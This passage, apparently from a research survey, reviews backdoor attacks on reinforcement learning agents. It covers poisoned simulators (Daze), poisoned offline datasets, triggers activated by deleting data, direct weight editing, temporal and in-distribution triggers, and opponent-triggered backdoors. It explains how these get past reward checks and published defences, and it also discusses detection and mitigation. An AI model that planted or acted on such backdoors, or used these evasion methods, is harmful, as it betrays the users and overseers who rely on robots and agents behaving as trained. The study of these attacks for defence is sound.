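Daze was the only attack that succeeded on all five tasks, although it had the least access. Rathbun and colleagues adapted the other two attacks to continuous actions by making the forged reward depend on the distance from the target, and this change may account for some of the gap. In the UNIDOOR tests on another simulation of Hopper, TrojDRL's plain rewards of ±1 had almost always produced the target action, though they greatly reduced normal performance. The comparison did not include UNIDOOR itself.

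The 1% also excludes the dazed steps, which added another 2.0% of training steps on Half Cheetah and 2.3% on Intersection, but only 0.3% on Hopper. The length of the penalty mattered more than the number of triggers. On Hopper, attack success rose from 40% with one random step per unit of error to 96% with sixteen. Raising the share of triggered steps from 1% to 2% made the attack slightly worse.

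On four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, Daze reached between 97.6% and 99.9%, about level with attacks that read and change rewards. Rathbun and colleagues also report higher benign returns for Daze than for those attacks, but the comparison with Q-Incept is doubtful. The returns they list for Q-Incept are identical to those in the 2025 paper at poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.1%. At 0.3%, the 2025 paper gives Q-Incept a return of 583 on Pac-Man, close to Daze's 592, while Rathbun and colleagues list 457.

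### From the simulator to real robots

Rathbun and colleagues took policies trained in Intersection and Waiter, which are simulated copies of real rooms, and ran them on physical robots with depth cameras. In Intersection, a small wheeled Turtlebot2 must wait for another robot to pass before crossing. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling in front of the robot. During training, the simulator varied the shape's size and position so that the policy would recognise the real object.

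Without the foam, both robots completed their tasks. With it, the Turtlebot drove forward into the other robot, in one case after it had already begun to stop. The Fetch spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The videos, and the speeds recorded in two runs for each robot, show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to hardware, but not how often it would. The test conditions were also favourable, because plain walls on all sides kept other objects out of view.

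Rathbun and colleagues present these as the first backdoors to carry over to real robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (January 2026) also reports attacks on a real TurtleBot3, so their claim to be first is open to dispute.

Checking rewards does not expose Daze, because every reward is genuine. Robotics developers often add noise to actions and images on purpose, a practice called domain randomisation, so that a policy trained in simulation can cope with the real world. A malicious developer could present Daze's random actions and odd images as part of this practice. Rathbun and colleagues argue this but did not test it on people inspecting a simulator. They recommend simulators whose code the user can read, but admit that an inspection may miss the attack.

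### Poisoned datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded experience, anyone who contributes records can try to plant a backdoor. BAFFLE adds a trigger to some of the records, replaces their actions with those of a deliberately bad agent, and raises their rewards to near the top of the dataset's range, where clipping would not affect them either.

Offline training algorithms have a partial defence. An agent that cannot try actions out may overestimate those it has never seen, so these algorithms discourage actions that differ from those in the data. CQL lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, and BCQ chooses only among actions that resemble recorded ones. A crude malicious action may also look unfamiliar, and the algorithm will then avoid it despite its high reward.

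Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack to get past this caution while altering only 5% of the records. They first train a value network on the clean data and find the records it predicts worst, on the theory that these have the most influence on training. They then make three changes to each chosen record:

- **The state.** They pick a measurement that normally moves together with others and set it to its 95th percentile, leaving the rest alone. Every value is plausible by itself, but the combination is rare.
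- **The action.** They start from the recorded action and shift it slightly in the direction that most reduces its estimated value. The result is a poor action that still resembles the data.
- **The reward.** They raise it to a high value from within the dataset. The text gives this as the maximum and the published procedure as the 75th percentile.

Zhao and colleagues measured success by the return the agent earned while the trigger appeared, not by how often it took a particular action. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, a CQL agent earned 3,430 normally and 452 when the trigger appeared on every tenth step. When the altered records were chosen at random instead of by prediction error, the agent still earned 2,972, so most of the effect depended on how the records were chosen. BAFFLE, with 10% of the records altered, reduced the return from 3,402 to 1,336.

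The damage depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appeared on every twentieth step, the same Walker2d agent still earned 3,166. On Half Cheetah with CQL, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 2,873 and 2,944. Altering more records could expose the attack, since at 10% the normal return on Walker2d fell to 2,382 and the agent would have looked faulty. The published tables give no spread between training runs, so small differences in them mean little.

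A contributor may also be able to activate a backdoor later by withdrawing data. In *UBA-ORL*, the attacker submits one batch of ordinary backdoor records and a second batch with the same trigger and equally high rewards but good actions. The backdoor stays weak while the agent is trained on both batches, because they reward conflicting actions for the same trigger. The attacker then files a privacy request to delete the second batch, and the provider retrains the agent without it.

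Across six combinations of task and algorithm, ten triggered steps in a row reduced the return by about 10% on average before the deletion, and by 23 percentage points more after it. With one algorithm on Hopper, the drop in return grew from 173 to 934, while deleting the same number of clean records raised it only to 244. The result was less clear in other cases. In one Walker2d case, the drop grew because the return without the trigger rose, while the return with the trigger hardly changed. The attack also requires the provider to delete one of a contributor's two batches and keep the other.

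Agents that learn by imitation do not use rewards, so defences based on inspecting rewards cannot be applied to them. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, 2025) describes backdoors in policies trained only to copy demonstrations, where simple edits to the dataset were enough to implant the backdoor.

### Tampered components and edited weights

Vyas and colleagues attacked two other points in the supply chain. Their first attack, TrojanentRL, still relies on changed rewards, but it adds the trigger and alters the rewards through a modified experience buffer inside a software library. Its success rate on six Atari games ranged from 23% to 100%, as uneven as TrojDRL's. Their second attack, InfrectroRL, uses no rewards or training data. The attacker edits a finished network so that a path of one neuron per layer connects the trigger's pixels to the target action.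 The path stays inactive on ordinary screens and overrides the other actions when the trigger appears. The edit takes minutes on a graphics processor. In all six games, the trigger produced the target action at least 99% of the time, and the agents kept between 85% and 100% of their normal performance. The attack also got past two published defences. Editing the weights directly avoids UNIDOOR's difficulty in teaching a backdoor to a fully trained agent through rewards.

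### Training methods that keep networks able to learn

That difficulty may come from loss of plasticity, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning new behaviour as training continues. The methods developers use to counter it could also make a network more receptive to a backdoor. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven such methods and five combinations of them in 14,664 training runs. The runs covered 47 backdoors and four attacks: TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR. All four attacks forge rewards, so the results may not carry over to Daze or to backdoors implanted by editing weights.

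The methods made little difference when the attacker was present from the start of training. When the attacker instead took a finished agent and trained it further, six of the seven methods tended to weaken the backdoor, but they often also hurt performance on the agent's real task. Weight clipping, which keeps every weight in the network within fixed bounds, reduced attack success by 17% on average and normal performance by 20%. Ma and colleagues found that backdoors tend to rely on a small number of unusually large weights, which clipping shrinks.

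The exception was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training towards solutions that still work if the weights change slightly. On three simulated robots, SAM raised average attack success from 17.8% to 32.6% and also improved normal performance. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher attack success to SAM amplifying the training signal from the backdoor and then settling on weights where later training does not easily disturb the backdoor. The strongest combination that included SAM reached 41.8%, so more than half of the attempts to trigger the backdoors still failed.

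The six weakening methods offer limited protection against someone who republishes a finished agent, because the attacker runs the extra training and could probably leave out weight clipping and turn on SAM.

The study also suggests a way to detect tampering during training. Without SAM, planting a backdoor made the training loss far more sensitive to small changes in the weights, and the range of this sensitivity grew more than sevenfold. A developer could watch for sudden jumps in sensitivity, but normal levels vary so much between tasks that Ma and colleagues could not set a general threshold. SAM removes nearly all of the extra sensitivity, so this check would probably miss the backdoors that SAM strengthened.

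## What can serve as a trigger in a sequence of observations

Most attacks described so far use a trigger that fits in one observation, such as a patch on a Breakout screen. But an agent receives a long series of observations, which gives an attacker other options.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Can it arise without an attacker? | Does the agent need memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in one frame | Nine recoloured pixels in the corner of a game screen | No | No |
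| In-distribution trigger | Lava squares that happen to form a cross | Yes, but rarely | No |
| Pattern over several steps | Four numbers in a row that rise and fall in a set way | Often yes, but rarely | Yes |
| Brief signal | A mark that appears for one step and changes where the agent goes afterwards | Depends on the signal | Yes |

These kinds of trigger overlap, since a brief signal can also be a natural arrangement of objects. An opponent's move, a printed sign or a phrase in a tool's output can serve as a trigger too.

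### Triggers that belong to the environment

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that the environment can produce. If a Breakout agent received the ball's speed, direction and position as numbers, a particular combination of these values could be such a trigger. A "simple" trigger is a pattern in observations that the environment cannot produce, such as a game screen with one corner greyed out.

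Ashcraft and Karra's main example is a grid in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping on lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and three extra lava squares lie nearby. When the agent sees the extra squares form a cross or a "T" with the river, the altered environment rewards it only for stepping into the lava of that pattern. Ashcraft and Karra treat normal and triggered behaviour as two tasks that one network learns in parallel, and found that training often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data contained the trigger. Their agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and stepped into the pattern in 94 of 100 with it.

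That result comes from a single agent. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (*Backdoors in DRL*, 2025) trained more than 3,000 models in four environments, usually running eight clean copies of the environment alongside two with the trigger. The table shows how many models reached 95% success. Honest models were scored on the normal task, and backdoored models on the attacker's task.

| Environment | Trigger | Honest models | Backdoored models |
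|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | All numbers in the observation multiplied or shifted (not in-distribution) | 92.2% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | A cross or arrow of lava squares | 100% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | Particular colours on certain wall squares | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two cubes at fixed angles to a robot | 100% | 99.6% |

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder to teach. The table only partly supports this, because the hardest and easiest triggers are both in-distribution. The cubes were probably easy to learn because they moved with the robot and kept the same few sensor readings almost constant, much as overwriting those readings directly would.

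Natural triggers also complicate training and testing. In Randomized LavaWorld, ten lava squares appear in random positions, and an agent may reach the goal without ever seeing the cross. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore placed the cross in or near the agent's view and recorded whether the agent saw it. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. The trigger makes it choose the other object. Early backdoored agents often chose wrongly when the wall colours merely resembled the trigger. To correct this, half of the clean environments included near-copies of the trigger and rewarded normal behaviour.

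An attacker can set off an in-distribution trigger by arranging objects in the world. Some out-of-distribution triggers also work this way. In the Daze experiments, the robots' own cameras picked up a foam shape that was foreign to their normal surroundings. Ashcraft and colleagues are therefore too strict in saying that an out-of-distribution trigger has to enter the data between the sensor and the network.

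### How an agent remembers a trigger

A network that receives only the current observation cannot recognise a pattern spread over several steps, or react to a trigger that has gone. A recurrent network can, because it passes some numbers from each step to the next. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type, each memory cell updates its value c as follows:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

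Here g is new information, the input gate i controls how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate f controls how much of the old value remains. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them at each step from the current observation and its memory. If the trigger writes a value into a cell and f then stays at 0.99, 86% of that value remains after 15 steps, compared with 21% if f stays at 0.9.

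In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) used such a network to keep a hidden policy running after the trigger disappeared. Their agent crosses a grid with holes in it and sees only the nine squares around it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to reach the top left. In some training episodes, a trigger appeared for one step at a random time, and from then on the reward depended on reaching the attacker's corner. On a 19×19 grid with 19 holes, the trained agent reached the user's corner in 96.2% of trials without the trigger and the attacker's corner in 99.4% of trials with it.

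Yang and colleagues then looked inside the network. In agents with and without the backdoor, some cells reacted briefly to the trigger and others didn't react at all. The backdoored agent also had cells that changed and stayed changed, which the other agents lacked. When the researchers edited these cells by hand, the agent switched destination but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that the cells store the goal rather than the ability to navigate, although it comes from a small number of agents.

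The same cells can change without a trigger. On an empty 23×23 grid, a size the agent had not trained on, they shifted at around step 24 after a series of ordinary observations, and the agent went to the attacker's corner. An attacker can make this rarer by penalizing it in training, but the agent may then miss some real triggers.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) spread the trigger over time in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent assigns incoming jobs to machines in a cloud data centre, and the trigger is a set of conditions on four to six successive values. In one example, the values 0.42, 0.47, 0.05, 0.17 set off the backdoor. One condition is that the third value is more than 0.4 below the second. No single value looks unusual, and a customer could produce the pattern by sending suitable jobs.

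During training, the attacker waits until the pattern is complete and then replaces each reward r with 1 − r for a chosen number of steps, between three and seven in the main tests. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a range check would not detect the forged ones, which lie in the same range. The agent learns to make poor assignments for about that many steps and then return to normal. Performance dropped after 97.5% of triggers on average, and without a trigger it was 97.8% of that of an agent trained without the attack. The 97.5% figure counts any drop in performance, so it is not comparable with success rates that require a particular action. Yu and colleagues limited both the pattern and its effect to ten steps because their network had trouble retaining information for longer.

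If an agent has no memory, the attacker must keep showing the trigger. *UBA-ORL* compares triggers on 5 to 20 consecutive steps with triggers on every 10th, 20th or 50th step of an episode. The spread-out triggers did more damage after the attacker activated the backdoor by withdrawing data, but they also did more damage before that, when the backdoor was supposed to stay hidden.

### Optimising the trigger

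In most of these attacks, the researchers picked the trigger by hand. *TooBadRL* instead optimises it in three stages:

1. The agent trains without interference until a statistical test finds no further improvement between two successive sets of scores. On Hopper, an attack from the first step had kept normal performance near zero.
2. The attacker estimates how much each measurement in the state influences the policy, using Shapley values. These average the effect of replacing a measurement with its typical value over many combinations of the others. The most influential measurement becomes the trigger.
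3. A gradient search finds the value of that measurement, within its allowed range, that pushes the policy closest to the target action.

With the PPO algorithm, the optimised trigger reached 98% attack success on Hopper, compared with 2% for an in-distribution trigger based on Ashcraft and Karra's method. They developed that method on games and grid worlds, so it may have adapted poorly to a robot. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the in-distribution trigger reached 96%. Optimisation does not always help, since TrojDRL and UNIDOOR both did slightly better than TooBadRL on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The success rates in the results table are lower than those in the paper's introduction for all four tasks named there. The difference is negligible on Hopper but larger on Pendulum, where the table gives 90% and the introduction gives 97%.

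The third stage searches for a trigger value that already moves a policy trained only on the normal task towards the target action. This brings the trigger closer to an adversarial example, because a policy without the backdoor may react to it too. SpecDRL, the attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead hides the trigger in the parts of the state to which the agent is least sensitive. It alters the steps that most influence training and adjusts the rewards to keep value estimates consistent. The paper reports nearly 100% attack success on 12 Atari games with normal performance preserved.

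In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) optimise the trigger and the policy together. Their trigger changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions, while the observations remain accurate. In their example, a robot on a 6×6 grid receives a reward of 20 for reaching one kind of target, 2 for another and −10 for falling into a trap. The robot normally slips to each side with probability 0.1. The attacker, who sees the robot's position 80% of the time, can change this probability to 0 or 0.3 at any step.

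The planning method searches for the policy and trigger that together harm the robot most, provided that the policy achieves at least 1 − ε times the best possible return when the trigger is off. With ε at 0.2, the policy's value was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. At the higher setting, the robot's chance of moving in the intended direction falls from 80% to 40%, though Wei and colleagues describe the changes to the environment as small.

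This attack fits the definition of a backdoor only loosely, because the policy depends only on the robot's position and so acts the same in any given square whether the trigger is on or off. The attacker chooses routes that work well in normal conditions but badly when the robot slips at the wrong moments.

### Backdoor or bad policy?

Suppose an agent walks into lava whenever it sees a cross of lava squares. Crosses sometimes form by chance, so this behavior may come from a backdoor or from too little training on crosses.

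In principle, a behaviour is a backdoor only if someone planted it on purpose. But inspecting a network can't establish intent with certainty, because careless training and an attack could in theory produce identical weights. In that case, only the training history would distinguish them.

A buyer can get evidence of a backdoor by comparing a policy with honestly trained ones. In Colorful Memory, honest agents chose the wrong object in 2% to 5% of triggered episodes, while the selected backdoored agents did so in all of them. A difference this large and specific is hard to attribute to lack of practice. But the comparison can mislead. On Yang and colleagues' empty grid, an honest agent succeeded and the backdoored one failed, although nobody had planted that particular trigger. In Wei and colleagues' grid, even a policy that was optimal without the trigger (ε = 0) fell to 7.67 with it. If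 the grid has only one optimal policy, an honest developer would have produced the same policy, and the comparison would show no difference.

Triggers also differ in who can produce them. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) argue in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that a trigger should by definition appear only when an attacker intervenes. Their trigger is a missing brick in Breakout that looks plausible but could not arise in play, so the attacker must be able to alter the image. An attacker needs only a customer account to produce the cloud scheduler's trigger. Who can produce the trigger greatly affects the risk, but it cannot define a backdoor, because outsiders can also exploit a weakness that nobody planted. The definition has to remain based on intent, with the comparison as evidence of that intent.

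### What natural triggers mean for the proofs

The SleeperNets proof assumes that triggered states never occur in the clean task. This holds for a patch that the game cannot render, but not for an in-distribution trigger.

A trigger that can appear in ordinary episodes lowers a backdoored policy's average return only slightly if it is rare. If the policy acts exactly like an honest one until the trigger appears, its average return can fall short by at most p × D, where p is the chance that the trigger appears in an ordinary episode and D is the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In Colorful Memory, D is at most 1. One version of the trigger uses nine wall squares with six possible colours each, so p is 1 in 6⁹, or about 1 in 10 million. Another uses only three squares, so p is 1 in 216, and a buyer who ran 1,000 test episodes would see the trigger about five times. The bound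 covers only the loss in normal use. Training may still fail to teach the backdoor, because natural triggers come with genuine rewards that teach the agent to ignore them.

When the trigger is a pattern over several steps, the assumption has to apply to the whole series of observations. In Ashcraft and colleagues' work with cubes, any single frame could occur naturally, but two cubes would almost never follow the robot for a whole episode by chance. They counted the trigger as in-distribution because their network received one frame at a time. A network with memory might be able to distinguish the triggered sequence from a natural one.

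A trigger that the agent must remember creates another difficulty, because once it has gone, the current observation is the same as in a clean episode. The usual solution is to add a marker to the state that records whether the trigger has appeared, so that the policy again depends only on the current state, as the theory requires. Yang and colleagues define their task this way, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defences, similarly divides all states into normal and triggered ones. But the real agent doesn't receive this marker, so it has to remember whether the trigger has appeared, which it failed to do on the empty grid.

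## Why one triggered action can cost a whole task

A classifier that mislabels one image can still label the next one correctly. An agent may not get that chance, because its action helps decide what it faces next. The argument that backdoors do more damage in agents than in classifiers has three premises:

- An action changes what the agent observes next. A robot that steps off a path has to carry on from wherever it lands.
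- Some states are impossible to leave, or take a long time to leave. A crash is the obvious example.
- The trigger or its effect can last. A recurrent network may remember a trigger that has gone, a language model may still have the trigger in its context (the text it reads before each step), and an attacker who is still present can show the trigger again.

If the premises hold, the loss can grow with the length of the task. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and the agent earns a reward of 1 on each step unless it is failing. The trigger first appears at step 10.

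| What happens from step 10 | Triggered steps | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never recovers | 1 | 91 |
| The agent recovers after three steps | 1 | 3 |
| The agent recovers each time, but the trigger returns every ten steps | 10 | 28 |
| The trigger stays until the end | 91 | 91 |

In a task of 1,000 steps, the agent that never recovers would lose 991 steps, while the agent that recovers after three steps would lose only 3. Amplification therefore depends on whether the agent recovers. If the trigger stays until the end of the 100-step task, the agent also loses 91 steps, but that is no worse than a classifier getting 91 images wrong because an attacker put the trigger on all 91.

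### Adding up the loss

A standard result, the performance difference lemma, makes this accounting exact for any task. Let V and Q be the values of an honest policy, and let V_trig be the return a backdoored agent can expect when the attacker uses the trigger. The disadvantage of an action is V(s) − Q(s, a), the return the agent gives up by taking action a once and playing honestly afterwards. The lemma is

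V(s₀) − V_trig(s₀) = average of Σ γᵗ · [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] = D/(1 − γ),

where s₀ is the starting state, the states sₜ and actions aₜ are those of the backdoored agent, and D is its average disadvantage per step, with later steps counting for less.

The proof uses the fact that, on average, Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), so each bracket equals V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁). In the sum, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves only V(s₀) minus the discounted rewards, which is the gap in return. The cancellation works however the agent picks its actions, so the lemma covers an agent whose actions depend on a trigger.

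*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) used the lemma to study how to improve a policy safely, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work from 1960. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the loss is the sum of the disadvantages, as the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* shows. In the 100-step example, the honest agent expects to earn 91 more when it reaches step 10. A fatal action reduces that to 0, so its disadvantage is 91. All later disadvantages are 0, because no later action can reduce the expected reward further. If the agent instead recovers after three steps, the disadvantage is 3.

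The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, only converts the average disadvantage per step into a total, so it doesn't prove that errors multiply. Any amplification is already included in the disadvantages, which are large when a single action rules out most of the later reward.

### Compounding errors

The disadvantage of an action assumes that the agent acts normally afterwards, but an agent that a trigger has pushed into unfamiliar states may keep making mistakes without any further trigger. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert's demonstrations and may know little about states the expert never visited.

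*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task lasts T steps, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the imitator errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The imitator's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If errors did not affect later steps, the excess would be at most Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, these limits are 10 and 0.1. If every step from the first mistake onward has a loss of 1, the expected total loss is about 4.9, and doubling the length of the task raises it to about 18.8.

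Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that takes recovery into account. The excess loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the imitator itself visits, and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is a small constant. When it cannot, u can be as large as T, in which case the bound again grows with the square of the task's length.

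These bounds describe accidental mistakes, which can become rarer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that an imitator's shortfall in reward need not grow with the length of the task if the total reward stays within a fixed range. The imitator must use the same network at every step and train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. Experiments on Walker2d and an Atari game showed the predicted pattern. The proof bounds how far the imitator's whole episodes differ from the expert's, and training data can make that difference small. However, an attacker with a working trigger can make the agent depart from the expert's behaviour at will, so the damage depends on u, the reward lost through one mistake.

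Recovery also depends on how the agent learned. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding errors, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what the imitator should have done in the states it reached, and trains on the answers. This teaches the imitator to correct its own mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives similar practice, since the agent makes many mistakes while exploring. An agent trained by reinforcement learning should therefore recover from a triggered action better than one that only copied demonstrations, at least in states it has seen.

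Feedback does not always help when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. The imitator has not seen enough to predict how the system will respond, so its attempts to copy the expert's corrections can push the system further off course. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. A single triggered push might likewise fade unless the robot's own corrections enlarge it.

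This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues found no growth with task length in tests on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also reduced the problem with action chunking, in which a robot carries out several actions before it uses a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy together with more exploratory training data. Chunking could be a drawback in a backdoored robot, because the robot might carry out a whole block of triggered actions before it used a new observation.

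### How many wrong actions it takes

Kiourti and colleagues used a test they called time to failure to get the Breakout figures given earlier, 24 screens to lose a life against 723 for an honestly trained agent. Starting at a random moment in a game, they put the patch on every screen until the agent lost a life. The agent trained with the weak targeted attack lasted 26 screens on average, and the one trained with the untargeted attack lasted 20. Without the patch, those two agents lasted 621 and 741 screens.

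The patch stayed on every screen, so the test measures the effect of an attacker's continuous control, not the effect of one triggered action. One wrong move would often do no harm, since the ball takes about 20 screens to return and the paddle has time to move back. The untargeted attack's random actions ended a life as quickly as the target action did, which suggests that the damage came from losing competent control for one flight of the ball. Losing a life also does not end the game. When Kiourti and colleagues measured scores over whole games, they left the patch off a few screens at the start and after each lost life so that the agent could put the ball back into play.

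Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest number of wrong actions that would ruin an episode. They used adversarial examples on agents trained without backdoors, but a wrong action has the same immediate consequences whether an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger causes it. One wrong steering command was enough to make a simulated racing car crash or lose control, and two wrong moves were enough in Pong and Breakout. A second version, which learned when to attack, needed one wrong action on Hopper, two on an inverted pendulum, three on Walker2d and five on Half Cheetah.

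Those actions had to come at the right moment. In one drive, no steering command at step 36 would have put the car in serious danger, but at step 64 one would have. In another drive, the dangerous moments came near a corner. An older attack intervened whenever the agent strongly preferred one action over the others, which often happened on straight road, and it needed about 80 of the 400 steps to do the same damage.

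A backdoor attacker usually has fewer options than Sun and colleagues' attacker, who could choose the most harmful action for each moment. Many backdoors have one fixed target action, and an attacker who leaves an object by the road as a trigger may not control exactly when the agent sees it. A backdoor will therefore often need more triggered steps than the attacks in these experiments did.

*BAFFLE* (2022) tested backdoored agents by showing them the trigger for 20 steps in a row and then removing it. Average returns fell by 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on Half Cheetah and 64.7% on Walker2d. A Half Cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the trigger was present for only 2% of it, and most of the loss probably came after the trigger was removed. The same number of triggered steps did less damage when they were spread out, apparently because the robots could recover more easily from one bad action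 than from 20 in a row.

The damage from a triggered action can depend heavily on how much time the agent has to recover. Zhao and colleagues' Walker2d agent lost most of its return when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, but little when it appeared every 20. This is plausibly because the robot could regain its balance in 20 steps but not in 10.

An external defence can also help an agent recover faster. *Plan2Cleanse* describes a trigger's effect as a drift that builds up over several steps. Its defence replans the agent's next few actions when an opponent's move resembles a known trigger. In a contest between simulated humanoids, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

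### Attack success rate and harm

Attack success rate, as Rathbun and colleagues define it in *SleeperNets*, is a reasonable test of whether a backdoor exists but a poor measure of damage, because it includes none of these effects. In the 100-step example, a backdoor that works every time but allows recovery lowers total reward by 3, while one that works half the time but causes permanent failure lowers it by 45.5 on average.

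A low success rate can also understate the danger if the attacker can keep trying and a single target action is fatal to the task. Suppose the agent takes the target action in only 5% of triggered states, independently each time. Over 24 triggered screens, it has about a 71% chance of taking that action at least once.

*SleeperNets* also measures its rate on states from an undisturbed episode, whereas the loss in the lemma depends on the states the agent reaches while the attacker is using the trigger. Kakade and Langford warn that actions can matter little in the states one policy visits and a great deal in the states another visits. In Breakout, for example, an agent whose target action is "move right" will soon have the paddle against the right-hand wall. Further triggered moves then count as successes, but their only effect is to keep the paddle away from the ball.

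The return with the trigger present is a better guide to harm if the study reports how long the trigger lasted. To measure amplification, a tester could show the trigger for one step, remove it and record the reward over the rest of the episode. Repeating this at many points in the task would show how much the effect depends on when the trigger appears.

### Long tasks can hinder the attacker

The more later reward an action forfeits, the more it harms the task and the harder it is to teach. In the earlier example, the target action's disadvantage was 99, and a fixed forged reward had to exceed half of that, or 49.5. An attacker who relies on fixed rewards will therefore find the most harmful actions the hardest to implant, and longer tasks increase the difficulty.

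Some attacks avoid this obstacle. SleeperNets cancels the later rewards, Daze never carries out the target action during training, and an attacker who edits a finished network's weights does not need rewards. Long tasks can still weaken a backdoor that relies on the agent's memory of a brief trigger, because that memory may fade before the agent reaches the attacker's goal.

### Games, robots, and agents that send, buy or delete

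In games, actions affect later observations, but bad states are often temporary. A Breakout player who loses a ball gets another, and a lost match doesn't affect the next one. An attacker can easily keep a trigger present, either by leaving a patch on a screen they control or by repeating a move as an opponent.

The case for amplification is stronger for robots. A fall or collision may be impossible to undo, and in the driving simulator that *BAFFLE* used, a collision brings a penalty and ends the task. But controllers correct small errors many times a second, so the harm from one wrong action depends on the robot's speed, its balance and what is nearby. The target action may also determine how long a physical trigger stays in view, because a robot that stops in front of the trigger keeps seeing it, while one that turns away may lose sight of it.

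An agent that sends messages, buys things or deletes files can do serious harm without any amplification. If it emails a private document to an attacker at step 10, it can still complete the remaining 90 steps correctly. If the reward measures only whether the task was finished, the leak has a disadvantage of 0, and the lemma would give a loss of 0. To count the leak, the reward has to include its harm, which may not depend on the task's length.

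A trigger can also keep affecting these agents, because text that enters the context often stays there for later steps. Whether the damage is permanent depends partly on the software around the agent. A user can't take back a password that an attacker has read, but a shop may cancel an order, and a backup can restore a deleted file. Requiring a person to approve payments, or keeping deleted files for 30 days, gives the user time to stop or reverse a triggered action.

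## Triggers set off by other agents, in games and in teams

Most of the attacks described so far need a way to put the trigger into the agent's observations, such as altering an image or tampering with a simulator. An attacker who takes part in the same task can use their own actions as the trigger, because the agent observes them. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Another driver can't make a landmark disappear from the car's camera image, but can change the image by driving in a particular way.

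In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions, so the transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). If the second player follows a fixed policy, the first player faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the opponent is part of the environment. An attacker who controls the opponent therefore controls part of what the first player observes, and can use the opponent's moves as a trigger if they are legal and the first player can see them.

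### BackdooRL: a player that loses on cue

In BackdooRL, the attacker trains the victim, and the trigger is an opponent that stands still for a moment. The victim, a recurrent network, has to keep losing after the opponent starts moving again. Its memory of the trigger fades, so Wang and colleagues wanted it to lose as quickly as possible. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a policy that loses fast. The opponent's policy stays fixed, and the agent maximises the sum of γᵗ(c − rₜ), where r is the normal reward and c is a negative constant. The minus sign makes losing attractive, and c makes every extra step costly.
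2. Write a short program that follows a winning policy until the opponent shows the trigger, and the losing policy afterwards.
3. Have this program play many games against an opponent that sometimes shows the trigger, and record them.
4. Train one LSTM to imitate the recordings. They contain no marker for whether the trigger has appeared, so the network has to learn this from the opponent's movements.

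A buyer who read the program from step 2 would find the switch between policies, but after step 4 the switch exists only in the network's weights.

An agent that does nothing often loses slowly. In a race between two four-legged "ants", for example, a motionless ant blocks its opponent's path. Across the four test games, the trained losing policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

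The games use simulated bodies that the agents must learn to control. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to finish lines on opposite sides. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, an agent wins if it touches its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls. The table gives the victim's results, and the remaining games were ties.

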